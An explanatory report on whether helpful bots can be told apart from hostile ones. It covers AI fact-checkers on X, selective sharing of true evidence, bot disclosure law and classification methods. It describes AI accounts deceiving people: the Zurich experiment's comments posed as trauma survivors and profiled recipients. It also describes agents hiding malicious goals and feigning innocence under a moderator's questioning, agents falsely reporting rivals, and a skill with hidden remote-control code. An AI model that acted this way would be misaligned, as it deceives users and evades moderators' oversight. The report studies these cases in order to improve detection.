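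Overall, ChatGPT's fact-checks didn't significantly change how well people told true headlines from false ones, even though 18 of its 20 verdicts on the false headlines were right. Human fact-checks widened the gap between belief in true and false headlines by about 18 points. Nearly all of this came from a 15.63-point rise in belief in true headlines, while belief in false ones hardly changed.

ChatGPT-3.5, now long out of date, often replied that it had no information about whether an event had happened. Agents that search the web have less reason to give that answer. But a lower error rate doesn't make each wrong verdict less harmful. If people come to trust AI fact-checks more because they are usually right, a rare mistake could do more damage than one did in 2023.

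### Posts that turn out to be true

The human fact-checks in that experiment helped mainly by confirming true headlines. AI note writers on X can't publicly confirm that a post is true, although there is plenty of demand for such confirmation.

Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests for Grok to verify a post, made by users in January and February 2026. After excluding deleted posts and replies, they had 29,294 posts. Grok gave a verdict of true or false on 19,042 of these, and judged 51.4 per cent of those 19,042 to be true. If its verdicts are roughly right, the posts people doubted were about as likely to be accurate as false.

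The verdicts are Grok's own, so the figure depends on its accuracy. Wack and Warren had a Perplexity model check a sample. Among the cases it could resolve, its verdicts matched 84.2 per cent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8 per cent of its "false" ones. Treating Perplexity's verdicts as correct would change the share of true posts only slightly, to 50.2 per cent. Some users were mocking a post rather than asking a real question, but excluding them raised the share only to 53.2 per cent. Grok gave a mixed verdict on another fifth of the posts it answered about, and all these figures exclude those posts.

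Only 3.3 per cent of the 29,294 posts carried a displayed Community Note, so the notes offered these users little help. The share was 7.0 per cent among posts that Grok rated false and 1.6 per cent among those it rated true. Every note on the posts rated true called the post misleading, but over a third of these notes added context or corrected a detail without disputing the main claim, so they didn't necessarily contradict Grok.

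No displayed note confirmed a post, because X's rules don't allow such notes to be displayed. Anyone who writes a note must classify the post as either potentially misleading or not misleading. Raters can vote on both kinds of note, but Wack and Warren found that the scoring code gives helpful status only to notes that classify the post as potentially misleading. The code's rules for rejecting notes apply to both kinds.

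X at first assigned statuses to confirming notes. It paused this in March 2022, explaining that raters often said such posts didn't need a note, and later resumed it without allowing helpful status. The ratings from 2022 don't support this explanation well. Raters gave "doesn't need a note" as a reason in 11.2 per cent of their negative ratings of confirming notes, but in 49.4 per cent of their negative ratings of notes that called a post misleading. According to its documentation, X plans to allow helpful status for confirming notes eventually.

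Contributors write confirming notes anyway. Wack and Warren counted 2,981 of them on 1,557 of the posts that users had asked Grok about, more than a quarter of all notes on those posts. Raters marked them helpful more often than notes that called a post misleading (60.6 per cent of ratings against 50.0 per cent). Across all of Community Notes, confirming notes have done slightly worse than the others since 2023, so they may be most useful on posts that people have already expressed doubt about.

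Professional fact-checkers rarely confirm claims either. In a collection of about 118,000 claims checked by 39 organisations, only 8 per cent were rated true. The exception is Wisconsin Watch, which answers readers' questions and rated 73.7 per cent of the claims it checked as true. This is probably because fact-checkers who choose their own subjects look for falsehoods, while readers ask about whatever they are unsure of.

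Displaying confirmations has risks. A post can be literally true but misleading in context, and a note confirming it would make it more persuasive. Readers might also start to doubt accurate posts that have no such note. But displaying only corrections has a similar side effect. In earlier experiments that Wack and Warren cite, labelling some false headlines made people more inclined to believe the unlabelled ones. Wack and Warren suggest that X should test confirming notes, with the same standards of evidence and agreement as other notes.

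The current rules also discourage AI writers from submitting notes that confirm a post. X's developer guide allows such notes by letting an agent classify a post as "not_misleading". But these notes can't add to the helpful total, and Miller and colleagues don't mention excluding them from the hit rate. If X counts them, and a writer with an 11 per cent hit rate devotes a fifth of its notes to confirmations, its hit rate would fall to 8.8 per cent at best and its daily quota would drop from 80 notes to 41.

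The note writers can only correct falsehoods in public, because X has given them no way to earn a good record by confirming the truth. Grok both corrects falsehoods and confirms the truth, but usually for an audience of a few dozen people. Classifying both as "fact-checking agents" would obscure this difference.

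## Can an account that spreads only accurate content still do harm?

An account that posts only true statements can still, as a whole, mislead people about the state of the evidence, who is speaking or how many people agree. Community Notes on X can mislead in a similar way. X displays no notes that confirm posts, so someone who judged X by its notes would think its posts were wrong more often than they are, even if every note were accurate.

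### Sharing only the convenient results

In 1954 the US tobacco industry's research committee sent a pamphlet about smoking to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers. It emphasised research that suited the industry and questioned the rest. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) built a computer model to test whether this method could work if nobody faked anything.

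In the model, scientists compare two actions, such as two medical treatments. Everyone knows that A succeeds half the time. B succeeds slightly more often, with probability 0.5 + ε, but the scientists know only that it is either better or worse than A by ε. Each round has four steps:

1. Scientists who think B is better try it n times. The others use A and learn nothing new about B.
2. Scientists update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to.
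3. Policymakers, who start out sceptical of B, update on the results of the scientists they follow.
4. A propagandist looks through all the results and sends the policymakers only those that favour A.

If B succeeds s times in n tries, the odds that B is better change by a factor of

((0.5 + ε) / (0.5 − ε))^(2s − n)

With ε = 0.05 and n = 10, a study with three successes multiplies the odds that B is better by about 0.45. A policymaker who had put the chance at 25 per cent would lower it to 13 per cent. Even though B really is better, about 26 per cent of ten-try studies have more failures than successes. If 20 scientists are all trying B, the propagandist has about five such studies to choose from each round.

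In many of the simulations, the scientists agreed on the truth while the policymakers became almost certain of the falsehood. The policymakers did better when they followed more scientists, when B was much better than A, and when studies were larger. With 1,000 tries instead of ten, fewer than one study in 1,000 would favour A. Adding scientists to the simulation often made the policymakers do worse, because they still followed the same number of scientists while the propagandist had more results favouring A to pass on.

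In a simpler example, with invented numbers, ten sound studies have examined a food additive. Seven found harm and three didn't, and a social media account shares only those three. Suppose a study finds harm 70 per cent of the time if the additive is harmful and 30 per cent of the time if it is safe, and that readers start out thinking the additive is equally likely to be harmful or safe.

| What the reader sees | Odds that the additive is harmful | Probability |
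|---|---|---|
| All ten studies | (7/3)⁴ | 97% |
| Only the account's three | (3/7)³ | 7% |
| All ten, then the account's three again, mistaken for new ones | 7/3 | 70% |

The account posts only accurate content in every row. The last row shows double counting, which Weatherall and colleagues allowed in their main model because repetition makes evidence more persuasive. When they removed double counting, the propagandist was weaker but the results were broadly similar.

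Every account selects what it posts, but this need not mislead readers who know what is left out. @LastQuake posts about earthquakes and never about quiet days, and its followers know this, so they don't conclude that the ground is always shaking. But the model's policymakers never allow for the fact that the propagandist chooses results by their conclusion. A reader who knew that there were ten studies, and that the account had shared every one that found no harm, could work out that the other seven found harm and would also arrive at 97 per cent.

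This reply works for accounts that select by topic and say so, but not for those that select by conclusion and let readers take the result for a fair sample. Good intentions don't make such selection harmless either. In another version of the model, Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who tried to be fair by sharing one result for each side every round. Policymakers took longer to accept the truth, and a bot with a rule to "present both sides" could have the same effect.

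### True stories with a misleading message

*Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) tested how headlines about COVID-19 vaccines affected willingness to be vaccinated, using survey experiments with more than 18,000 people. Headlines suggesting that the vaccine was dangerous lowered willingness, whether or not they were true. The researchers then combined these effects with the number of views that vaccine links received on Facebook in the first three months of 2021.

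"Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook" estimates that links flagged by fact-checkers lowered vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points per US Facebook user, while unflagged links that cast doubt on vaccines lowered them by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much. The unflagged links had a larger effect because more people saw them. One *Chicago Tribune* story, about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after being vaccinated, had about 55 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links together.

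These are estimates of intentions, extrapolated from a survey to people's feeds, and the researchers didn't observe who was vaccinated. The newspaper also had good reason to report an unexplained death. The problem is an account that collects such stories and posts nothing else. A report of one death is in effect a study with a sample of one, and Weatherall and colleagues found that propagandists who run their own research do best with the smallest possible studies. With 1,000 tries of B and ε = 0.05, a propagandist could run 1,000 one-try studies and publish only the 450 or so failures, all of them genuine.

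In *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news for promoting potentially misleading narratives*, Goel, Green and colleagues (2025) examined articles from reliable outlets that Twitter users shared between 2018 and 2021. Articles popular with people who also shared fake news were more likely than others from the same outlets to contain narratives found in misinformation. This is consistent with people using reliable reporting to support misleading claims, although it doesn't establish what they intended.

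*Junk News & Information Sharing During the 2019 UK General Election* (2020), an earlier and much smaller study, examined 22 of the most popular stories from junk-news sites. It found that nearly all used a cruder method, slanting established outlets' reporting, often by distorting or exaggerating it. A fact-checker could object to those distortions but has nothing to correct when an account posts the original article. A rating of source credibility, which is how Xu and Sasahara's bots came to be labelled "credible", will count such a post in the account's favour.

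### Invented names and faces

Askari and colleagues ran pro-news bots on Twitter that had men's or women's names, matching headshots and a history of posts about news. The bots' profiles said that researchers at the University of California, Davis, operated them to share "verified, factual, and quality news", but the profile text the researchers quote doesn't mention automation. A baseball fan who got a friendly reply about a pitcher would have had to open the profile to learn that researchers ran the account. The links led to reliable outlets, so the harm to any one person was probably no worse than an unwanted reply.

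There is a case against deceiving people for their own good even when the outcome is good. People use what they know about a speaker to decide how much weight to give a recommendation, and they give more to a fellow fan with nothing to gain than to a research program. They also can't refuse to take part in something they don't know about. And the operator alone decides what counts as a benefit, just as a sincere propagandist would.

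The usual defence of disguising a bot is that some things can't be studied, or done, in the open. This is partly true, since Reddit users in Oda's experiment were more likely to answer an apparent human than a declared bot. But the bots in Shirado and Christakis's colouring game helped about as much when players knew about them. An operator who claims to need a disguise should have to show that a labelled bot wouldn't work.

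Researchers at the University of Zurich relied on this defence in a much more serious case. On Reddit's r/changemyview, people post an opinion for others to argue against and give an award to anyone who changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers secretly posted more than 1,000 AI-written comments there, although the forum bans undisclosed AI. Some of the accounts posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some comments, the researchers first used a model to guess the recipient's age, gender, ethnicity and politics from their past posts.

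The researchers told the moderators only afterwards, and the moderators told the forum in April 2025. In a draft of the study, the researchers reported that the AI had changed people's minds at three to six times the human rate. They apologised for breaking the rules but defended the experiment. They said that they had checked each comment for harm before posting it, and that the public needed to know what malicious operators could already do. The moderators answered that other researchers had used the forum's posts to study AI persuasion without experimenting on its members. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the researchers decided not to publish.

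The disguise was not harmless, although the researchers had a point about realism, because volunteers who know they are arguing with an AI may react differently. Someone who changes their mind about sexual violence because an AI posing as a survivor disagreed with them has relied on a false statement, however sound the rest of the comment was. An accuracy check that covers an account's posts but not its biography would miss this.

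### True claims with false support

Platforms' rules against coordinated fake accounts apply whether or not the posts are true. Since 2018, Facebook (now Meta) has removed networks for "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", which it first described as groups of pages or people working together to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing. X's platform manipulation policy, inherited from Twitter, bars operators from using several accounts to inflate a post's prominence, but lets a business have an account for each branch. Such a rule would allow the 7News regional accounts but not the bot farm that X removed in August 2026.

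These rules treat a network of invented people who post the addresses of vaccination clinics the same as a network that posts lies. This is less harsh than it seems, because the operator can post the same addresses from one labelled account. The operator loses only the impression that hundreds of residents are recommending them.

An account that spreads only accurate content can still do harm by giving a false impression of how many people support it. *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50 of the EU AI Act*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, warns that people could mistake AI agents' likes and shares for genuine human opinion. Suppose 40 people repost an accurate report that a river is polluted, and a campaigner adds reposts from 360 automated accounts. Readers aren't misled about the water, but a councillor who uses the reposts to judge how many residents care would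 overestimate the number tenfold. The platform's ranking software may also push the report above equally accurate ones that have more real support.

The campaigner could reply that hostile operators inflate their own posts, so accurate posts need help to compete. The tactic may work for a while, but if anyone exposes the 360 accounts, the polluter can truthfully say that bots are behind the complaints, and the 40 real people become easier to dismiss. Labels would let readers discount the automated accounts, although GovAI cautions that labels could fail if people ignore them or if AI eventually generates most online content.

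### Accounts that change purpose

A check can cover only what an account has posted so far, even if the account is accurate, open about its operator and honest about its support. Ng and Carley cite accounts that began by posting about food and later called for violence during the conflict between India and Pakistan over Kashmir. They suggest that the operator of such an account may post harmless material between events to keep it going, or that someone may have hijacked it.

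The two cases would look the same to followers, but the difference matters for classification. In the first, the purpose was hostile all along and the restaurant tips were cover. In the second, the account passed from a benign operator to a hostile one, and the original classification was correct at the time.

Letting verdicts expire is better than treating every food account as a future threat, since people change too and almost any account can be hacked or sold. X's quotas for AI note writers already work roughly this way. Expiry limits how long an account can benefit from its past reputation, but it can't prevent the first bad post, which an operator may have spent years preparing for.

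### What the law requires accounts to disclose

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which requires people to be told about certain uses of AI, has applied since 2 August 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems until December 2027 but left the transparency duties in place. The one exception, according to Faegre Drinker (2026), was that systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to what they generate. That deadline has passed, so the whole article now applies.

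Two of its duties matter most for social media accounts. The provider of an AI system that interacts directly with people must design it to tell them that it is AI. An organisation that uses AI to write text informing the public about matters of public interest must label that text. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list AI bots on social networks among the systems covered by the first duty. They add that AI agents should disclose on whose behalf they act. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies.

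Neither duty has an exemption for helpful accounts. In one of the Commission's examples, a meteorological institute must label an AI-generated storm warning that it posts on social media. The institute could omit the label only if a competent person had reviewed the warning, including its facts, and someone held editorial responsibility for it. A provider can also skip disclosure if it is obvious that people are dealing with AI, but the Commission limits this to cases with "almost no doubt left".

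Other limits on the law's scope exclude some helpful accounts, along with some harmful ones. Simple rule-based programs don't count as AI. The first duty applies to interaction, which means a two-way exchange, so it probably doesn't cover a script that silently reposts what people have written, however many accounts it uses. Before the final guidelines appeared, GovAI argued that Article 50 probably also requires labels on agents' actions online. It proposed putting the labels in metadata, which readers wouldn't see unless a platform chose to display it.

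The EU's rules also exclude AI systems that researchers develop and use solely for science. For example, the European Commission says that a study of whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation needn't disclose the AI. The Zurich experiment might have qualified if the EU's rules had applied to it. Research ethics, data protection law and the forum's own rules would still apply.

California's law, passed in 2018, is much narrower. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code Section 17940* (2024) defines a bot as an online account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person", which leaves out many cyborgs. *Business and Professions Code section 17941* prohibits using a bot only if the operator intends to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication,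 and is trying to sell something or influence a vote. Operators who clearly disclose that the account is a bot are not liable under this section.

This law also has no exemption for helpful accounts, but one is hardly necessary, because an operator who posts accurate information seldom deceives anyone about its content, even under a false name. A court might have to decide whether selectively sharing true results counts as such deception. The table shows how both laws apply to some of the cases above.

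| Account | EU, Article 50 | California |
|---|---|---|
| Script that posts earthquake alerts from templates | Probably no duty | No duty |
| AI bot that replies to sports fans with links to reliable news | Must disclose, unless the research exclusion applies | Probably no duty |
| AI-written storm warning that nobody reviewed | Must carry a label | No duty |
| Scripted accounts with false names that repost a true claim to sway an election | Probably no duty | Unclear, since the identity is false but the content is true |

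The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025) analyses a broader California bill, which would have made all bots disclose that they are artificial, whatever their purpose, and answer truthfully when asked. The Assembly passed it by 77 votes to 2, but LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025) shows that a Senate committee held it in August 2025. It lapsed when the legislative session ended on 31 August 2026. The Assembly committee conceded that bad actors probably wouldn't comply, but it expected disclosures by everyone else to teach people how common bots are and make them more careful.

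## Can helpful accounts be told apart from hostile ones?

A platform that wants a class for helpful accounts needs a reliable way to decide which accounts belong in it. Otherwise the class will either protect nobody or let hostile operators claim its privileges. Bot detectors can't tell helpful accounts from hostile ones, since even a perfect detector would give a flood-warning bot and a scam bot the same score. The platform needs to test for an account's purpose, and any such test will misclassify some accounts.

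### When half the removals are mistakes

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 automated accounts are hostile, and a test catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 9,000. The test would flag 900 hostile accounts and 900 harmless ones. If the platform removed every flagged account, half of the removals would be mistakes, even though the test classifies nine accounts in ten correctly. If only 100 of the accounts were hostile, the same test would flag 90 hostile accounts and 990 harmless ones, and eleven removals in twelve would be mistakes.

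Removal can still be the right policy. Suppose removing a harmless account does 1 unit of harm and leaving a hostile one in place does M units. The table shows the total harm from three policies when 1,000 accounts are hostile.

| M | Remove nobody (1,000 × M) | Remove flagged accounts (100 × M + 900) | Remove every automated account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 950 | 9,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
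| 5 | 5,000 | 1,400 | 9,000 |
| 50 | 50,000 | 5,900 | 9,000 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 10,900 | 9,000 |

Removing only the flagged accounts does the least harm when M is between 1 and 81. If M is below 1, the platform should remove no accounts, and if M is above 81, it should remove every automated account. M may be below 1 for a bot that reposts dull advertisements and could be far above 81 for one that impersonates a flood agency.

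If human reviewers could identify every mistake among the 1,800 flagged accounts, they would prevent 900 wrongful removals. The review would be worthwhile if the cost of checking one account were less than half the harm of one wrongful removal.

### Questioning an agent about its purpose

A moderator can question an AI agent, which isn't possible with most scripted bots. *Moderation by Interrogation* (Al-Lawati, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses such questions to infer the goal that an operator has secretly given an agent on a social network. The moderator is a language model that considers five possible goals. The benign one is taking part in the discussion with no hidden agenda. The other four are covertly promoting a product, pushing a political narrative while sounding balanced, coaxing information or actions out of others, and spamming.

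The moderator first reads a post and estimates the probability that the agent behind it has each goal. It then asks the agent up to three questions. After each answer, it calculates how likely an agent with each goal would be to give that answer, and updates the probabilities. It flags the agent if the probabilities of the four malicious goals add up to at least 50 per cent.

The researchers tested this on simulated agents. GPT-5 wrote the agents' instructions to suit communities on Moltbook, and three small language models played the agents, writing new posts and replying to real ones. The main score, out of 1, combines how well the moderator separated malicious agents from benign ones and how well it named the malicious goal. The method scored 0.736 in the communities used to calibrate it and 0.684 in six others. Without the questions, the scores were 0.610 and 0.604.

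In the familiar communities, the moderator caught 67.2 per cent of malicious agents and wrongly flagged 9.1 per cent of benign ones. About 85 per cent of its flags were correct, partly because more than 40 per cent of the agents in the test were malicious. In the hypothetical population of 10,000 accounts, only 1,000 are hostile. At the same rates, the moderator would flag 672 hostile accounts and 819 harmless ones, so most of its flags would be wrong.

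Al-Lawati and colleagues consider wrongly flagging an account worse than missing a hostile one, the reverse of the usual assumption in security. If they are right, a platform should remove an agent only when the probability that it is hostile is well above 50 per cent.

When the researchers told malicious agents to behave benignly under questioning, the moderator caught slightly more of them, because ordinary participants don't suddenly claim innocence. A language model that simply judged the agents' answers caught fewer. The researchers didn't test stronger agents or ones trained to be malicious, so the result may not hold for a capable opponent. The moderator most often erred by mistaking malicious agents for ordinary participants, especially agents that pushed a narrative or sought information, since these stay on topic.

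Al-Lawati and colleagues acknowledge that a split between malicious and benign doesn't cover agents with benign instructions that cause harm by accident. This is the most important limit for helpful accounts. The AI note writer that misdated the Boston protest video may have been such an agent. If its purpose was honest, it could answer every question truthfully and pass even a perfect interrogation, so better lie detection wouldn't help.

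The benign class may also be too narrow. A health agency's bot might join a discussion to persuade people to get vaccinated, which is an outside goal even if the bot is open about it. One type of question suggests that the agent is serving an outside goal and invites it to disagree, but an honest health bot would have to agree. The test had no class for agents like this, so it doesn't show how the moderator would treat them.

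### When "non-adversarial" includes "unclear"

In *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, Wu, Li and Liu (2026), of the security company Palo Alto Networks, start from what software does rather than what its developer wants. A skill is an add-on package of code and instructions that gives an agent new abilities. The researchers compared the declared behavior of 49,943 skills with their actual behavior. In one example, a skill for editing presentations contained a line of hidden code that let a remote computer take control.

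They found 250,706 mismatches and classified 163,754 of them by likely cause, using a scheme with eight branches. Six branches are adversarial, such as data theft. One is non-adversarial and includes documentation errors and code left over from templates. The last is for ambiguous cases, which depend on the developer's purpose or lack enough evidence.

The paper's main result combines the non-adversarial and ambiguous branches. It attributes 81.1 per cent of the classified mismatches to developers' oversight and 18.9 per cent to adversarial intent. The first figure includes 8,004 ambiguous cases, according to a footnote. When these are counted separately, about 76 per cent of the mismatches are non-adversarial, 5 per cent are ambiguous and 19 per cent are adversarial.

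Combining the branches hardly changes the overall results, but it could change how a particular skill is handled. Wu and colleagues recommend better documentation for oversights and security review for adversarial cases. Assigning work by the two-way split would send unclear cases to the people who fix documentation. The researchers' separate plan for whole skills avoids some of this problem by including a middle level of review for suspicious skills.

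Even the non-adversarial branch only lists innocent reasons for a mismatch. It doesn't identify helpful skills, since a skill can have an innocent flaw without being useful to anyone. The human reviewers checked whether skills had the abilities the system reported, but they didn't check its labels for intent.

In a benchmark, Wu and colleagues' detector caught 92.8 per cent of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 2.2 per cent of harmless ones. But most of the malicious skills were synthetic, and it caught only 28 of the 44 real ones. The researchers advise anyone who uses the system to let developers appeal, which reduces the harm from a wrongful removal if the appeal is decided quickly.

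### How many impostors a helpful class can tolerate

A class for helpful accounts can be worthwhile even if some hostile ones get in. Suppose the platform admits 6,000 of the 9,000 harmless accounts and 50 of the 1,000 hostile ones, and exempts them from the test. The test then flags 300 of the remaining 3,000 harmless accounts and 855 of the remaining 950 hostile ones. Wrongful removals fall from 900 to 300, while 45 more hostile accounts escape removal.

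If M is 5, total harm falls from 1,400 to 1,025. The class would still reduce harm with up to 133 hostile accounts in it. This assumes that admission doesn't make those accounts more dangerous. If a badge makes readers trust them more, the platform can tolerate fewer of them.

Platforms can admit accounts in four main ways: by asking operators to declare their bots, registering the operators, examining past performance, or reviewing accounts continually.

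### Self-declaration

A label shows little more than that an operator is willing to call an account automated. Twitter began requiring labels in 2020, even for bots it considered "high-quality", according to The Star's *Not all Twitter bots are bad* (2020). X's *About automated account labels* lists bots that find vaccine appointments and bots that warn of disasters as examples of automated accounts.

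Reddit announced its policy in March 2026 under the heading "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)", as PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026) reports. Its "App" labels have appeared on account profiles since 31 March, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026).

Declaring a bot has almost no downside for its operator, though some people may be less willing to talk to a labelled bot. Declarations fail to separate helpful accounts from hostile ones because hostile operators can leave their bots unlabelled. Reddit asks an account to prove that a person is behind it only when it already suspects otherwise, according to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026). Hostile operators can also declare their bots to gain privileges. If a label alone exempted accounts from the test, all 1,000 hostile accounts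 could claim the exemption.

### Registration of the operator

Registration can show who is responsible for an account. X's label links a bot to the account of the person who manages it. X's *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, require written approval before anyone runs an AI bot that replies to users. X's *Developer Agreement* guidance says that even approved bots can't impersonate humans.

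The best-developed schemes are for web traffic rather than social media. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, keeps a directory of bots that identify themselves honestly and don't abuse their access. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* lists several ways for a bot to prove its identity. In one, called Web Bot Auth, the operator publishes a cryptographic key and the bot signs each request with a matching secret key, which prevents an impostor from producing the signature even if it copies the bot's name.

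An agent that proves its identity can still be refused access. In November 2025, AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud business, announced that its web firewall would automatically allow AI agents verified this way. Cloudflare used to let all verified bots through, but now a bot's category determines its access, according to The Decoder's *Cloudflare replaces its blanket AI bot block with granular controls* (2026). Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare's default for new sites has been to allow search crawlers but block AI agents and training-data crawlers on pages with advertisements (Cloudflare, *Your site, your rules*, 2026).

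Someone has to check the registrations, and the number of new bots submitted to Cloudflare each year has grown about sevenfold since 2023, according to Laxman's *BotBase for Operators*. Software now checks each bot's proof of identity and refers doubtful cases to staff. Registration may also reduce operators' privacy, so an activist whose bot criticises a government has good reason not to register.

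Registration fails when the name on the form belongs to a front organisation. It also proves less when many people use the same service. A website may trust the company that runs an agent but not every customer who gives it instructions, a problem Cloudflare calls "transitive trust".

Approval rules can exclude helpful bots too. X bans automated replies based on keyword searches alone. A bot that searched for false earthquake predictions and corrected them without being asked would break this rule, even if every correction were right. X also lists unauthorised automation as a form of inauthentic account, alongside fake personas, so an honest operator who hasn't followed the rules can be placed in the same broad class as an impostor.

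### A record of past performance

A good record, like the one that earns AI note writers a larger quota on X, shows what an account has done so far. If 100 randomly chosen posts from an account are all accurate, its error rate is probably below 3 per cent. That estimate applies to future posts only if the account keeps posting in the same way.

Records can also be manipulated. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated groups of agents that competed as marketers, chatbots or fishing fleets and could report one another for breaking rules. Half the agents in each group were bad actors. When every report led to removal, bad agents falsely reported their rivals. In two of the three settings, bad agents trained on unrelated harmful examples got good agents removed almost as fast as they were removed themselves.

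The researchers then gave each agent a reputation based on its valid reports, v, and false ones, f:

reputation = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

Reports from agents with poor reputations counted for less. But an agent that makes two valid reports for every false one keeps its starting reputation of 0.67 indefinitely. The researchers therefore made each false report more costly than the one before:

reputation = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

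With k = 3, the score of an agent that has made ten valid reports and five false ones falls to 0.21. This version ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent. The formula measures the reliability of an agent's reports rather than its posts, but an account could use accurate posts to offset damaging falsehoods in the same way. Ye and Steinhardt also acknowledge that their simulations treat agents as either good or bad.

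A useful new account has to wait for privileges while it builds a record, and someone has to check its work. Operators can also buy a record. Novaknown reports that Reddit upvotes cost two cents each, and that about 40 cents' worth can lift a planted post into the range that chatbots quote. Checked accuracy is harder to fake than popularity, but operators can buy an old account and get the previous owner's record with it.

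### Continuing review

A review can show whether an account's behaviour has changed since the last one. AI agents need these checks because their operators can change them easily. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen agents on Moltbook for a week. Among agents that used the same language model and differed only in the file describing their personality, the average length of contributions ranged from 9 to 261 words. Some agents can edit this file themselves. Wilson and colleagues didn't allow this in their study, but they cite cases in which agents' personalities drifted and the agents became hostile.

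A platform usually can't see such a file, so it has to compare an account's behaviour with its stated purpose. Cloudflare can remove a bot from its list if the bot's traffic doesn't match that purpose, or if an attacker takes over the bot's internet addresses. A social platform could similarly review an earthquake bot that began posting about an election, without first finding out why it had changed.

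Frequent review requires many calls to a language model. Al-Lawati and colleagues' moderator used about 18 for each post or comment it investigated. Checking only a sample requires fewer calls but misses more false posts. If a platform checks 5 per cent of posts at random, an account that publishes ten false posts has a 60 per cent chance of going undetected. Checking 20 per cent reduces this to 11 per cent.

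The four methods would treat the same accounts differently:

| Account | Self-declaration | Operator registration | Past record | Continuing review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile account posing as a local newspaper | Admits it if it declares | Excludes it if checks find the real operator | Admits it while its news is accurate | May catch it after it changes |
| Honest fact-checking agent that often makes mistakes | Admits it | Admits it | Excludes it if someone has checked its accuracy | Can limit it after mistakes |
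| Reliable account sold to a hostile buyer | Admits it | Admits it until the platform learns of the sale | Admits it | May catch it after it changes |

Registration is the only method that could exclude the false newspaper before it does anything wrong, but it does nothing about the honest agent's mistakes. To stop both, a platform has to check who runs an account and whether its information is accurate.
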